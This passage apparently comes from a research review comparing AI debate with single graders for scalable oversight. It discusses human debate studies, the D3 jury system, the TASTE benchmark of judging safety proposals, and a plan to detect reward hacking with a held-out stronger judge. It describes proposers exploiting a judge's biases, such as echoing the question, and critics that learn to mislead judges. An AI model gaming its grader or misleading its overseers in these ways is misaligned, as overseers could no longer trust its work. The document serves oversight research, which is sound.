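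Over 448 debates, these judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Over 448 consultancies, in which the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, it was only about five points higher, which was not statistically significant.

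When judges started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. Among people with mainstream views, 23% of all consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. An opponent can therefore offer some protection against misleading persuasion, even when neither side can prove its case.

The comparison with consultancy is also confounded. The researchers chose 51 of the consultancy judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. They had also practised the task. Their accuracy before they read the arguments was only slightly higher than in the consultancies, so they probably didn't know much more about the claims, but they may have been better at using what they read.

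People's answers before the debate give a rough baseline for their unaided accuracy. But the main results for model judges compare debate with consultancy, so they don't show how much debate adds to a single grader. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time after a debate. This rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs and told the debaters about them. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, reached 70.7%, 19 points higher than after consultancy. In a further analysis that included claims about climate change, the researchers report only that debate "sometimes" raised Qwen above its accuracy with no arguments.

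These claims were contested, but each had a known answer, and the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. The study is therefore closer to the debates about stories hidden from the judge than to grading an essay the judge can read in full.

### Advocates for open-ended answers

In *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)*, Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi (2024) directly compare debate with a single grader on open-ended answers. Their system chooses the better of two answers to a question, and they measure how often its choice agrees with human preferences. Advocates argue for each answer, a judge scores the arguments, and a jury of five models reads the transcript and votes. The jurors have different personas, such as a retired ethics professor and a technology entrepreneur. GPT-4-Turbo plays every role.

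On MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions, a single GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with people 72.5% of the time. A version with three advocates per answer, all writing independently, reached 85.1%. Another, with one advocate per answer and several rounds of replies between them, reached 86.3%. The gains were similar on two other benchmarks.

This looks like strong support for debate, but Harrasse and colleagues also varied the jury in the version with independent advocates:

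| Jury | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| One juror, no persona | 72.5% |
| One juror with a persona | 74.8% |
| Five jurors, no personas | 81.3% |
| Five jurors with personas | 85.1% |

One juror without a persona scored the same as the single judge. If that juror read the advocates' arguments, the arguments added nothing to the score, and the whole gain came from the extra jurors and their personas. If the first row instead reuses the single judge's result, the step to five jurors also includes the effect of adding advocates, and the table can't separate that from the effect of the extra jurors and personas. Testing a jury of five personas without advocates would have shown how much the advocates contributed.

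Letting the advocates answer each other added only 1.2 points and used about 50% more tokens. The whole system used 3.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as the single judge.

The personas raised agreement by 5.7 points on subjective tasks such as writing and role-play, but by only 0.5 points on coding, mathematics and factual questions. This suggests that a range of perspectives matters more when there is no single right answer. However, the reported scores with personas are about 81% for both kinds of task, which is hard to reconcile with the overall score of 85.1%. The experiments also involved no training, so they can't show whether advocates would protect the judge from a proposer that learns to exploit it.

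### Choosing between research proposals

Single graders do much worse on research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

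Scores from other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best-scoring model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well each proposal answered it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, so its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about four of the 18. If a judge with this bias supplied the reward, a proposer could learn to echo the question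 instead of improving the research.

These scores show how poorly a model can judge alone, but not whether a critic would help. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge did. If frontier models can barely tell which proposal is better, a critic's overall opinion would add little. The critic might still find a specific confound, which is easier than deciding which of two imperfect proposals is more valuable.

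The researchers' discussions suggest that talking a proposal over does not reliably bring people closer to a shared view. Across all judgments, agreement with researchers outside the discussion fell slightly, from 53% before it to 49% afterwards. Among strongly confident judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. This evidence is limited because the discussions were cooperative conversations between experts, and the figures for strongly confident judgments rest on only about 70 judgments at each stage.

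The labels are also limited because each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each. The benchmark measures agreement with fairly quick opinions, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which plans worked. Adding a critic to the same test would be straightforward. But with 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so a modest improvement would be hard to detect.

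### A stronger judge in place of the answer key

Kenton and colleagues suggest a way to study training on tasks without a checkable answer. Researchers would train a small proposer with a small judge and use a stronger judge, held out from training, in place of ground truth. They could train once with a single grader and once with debate, save the proposer at intervals, and have the stronger judge grade its answers. If the small judge's reward kept rising while the stronger judge's grades fell, the proposer would probably be exploiting the small judge. The stronger judge should see only the proposer's first answer, because a critic that had learned to mislead the small judge might also mislead the stronger one.

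This test works best when the two judges make different mistakes. Models' errors are often correlated, so a proposer trained against the small judge may learn a style that both judges overrate. A fall in the stronger judge's grades would be good evidence of reward hacking, but a rise could mean either better work or a shared bias.

Comparing debate with a single grader doesn't remove the problem, because the two methods may exploit the shared bias to different degrees. In this invented example, both runs start from the same score:

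| Training method | Change in true quality | Change from shared bias | Change in stronger judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single grader | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Debate | +0.06 | +0.03 | +0.09 |

Debate improves the work three times as much as the single grader does, yet the stronger judge prefers the single grader's result. The opposite mistake could occur if a constantly criticized proposer learned to fill its plans with caveats and both judges mistook that caution for quality. Debate would then appear to work better than it does.

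Researchers could look for shared errors before relying on the stronger judge. They could plant known confounds in otherwise sound proposals and count how many both judges miss. They could also have the stronger judge grade answers from a mathematics run in which a proposer hacked a single grader, to see whether the judge's grades fall when accuracy does. That would be a useful minimum standard, although a judge could pass by checking calculations and still be misled by an essay. Finally, people could grade a sample of answers from both methods without knowing which method produced them.

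The stronger judge would be more trustworthy if it also had better evidence. For research plans, it could see the results of experiments other teams had already run, as long as neither the proposer nor the small judge knew about them. Summaries of long documents may be easier to start with, because the stronger judge can check each claim against the full text. The TASTE results suggest that even the best model of August 2026 was not reliable enough to replace ground truth in judging the promise of new safety research.
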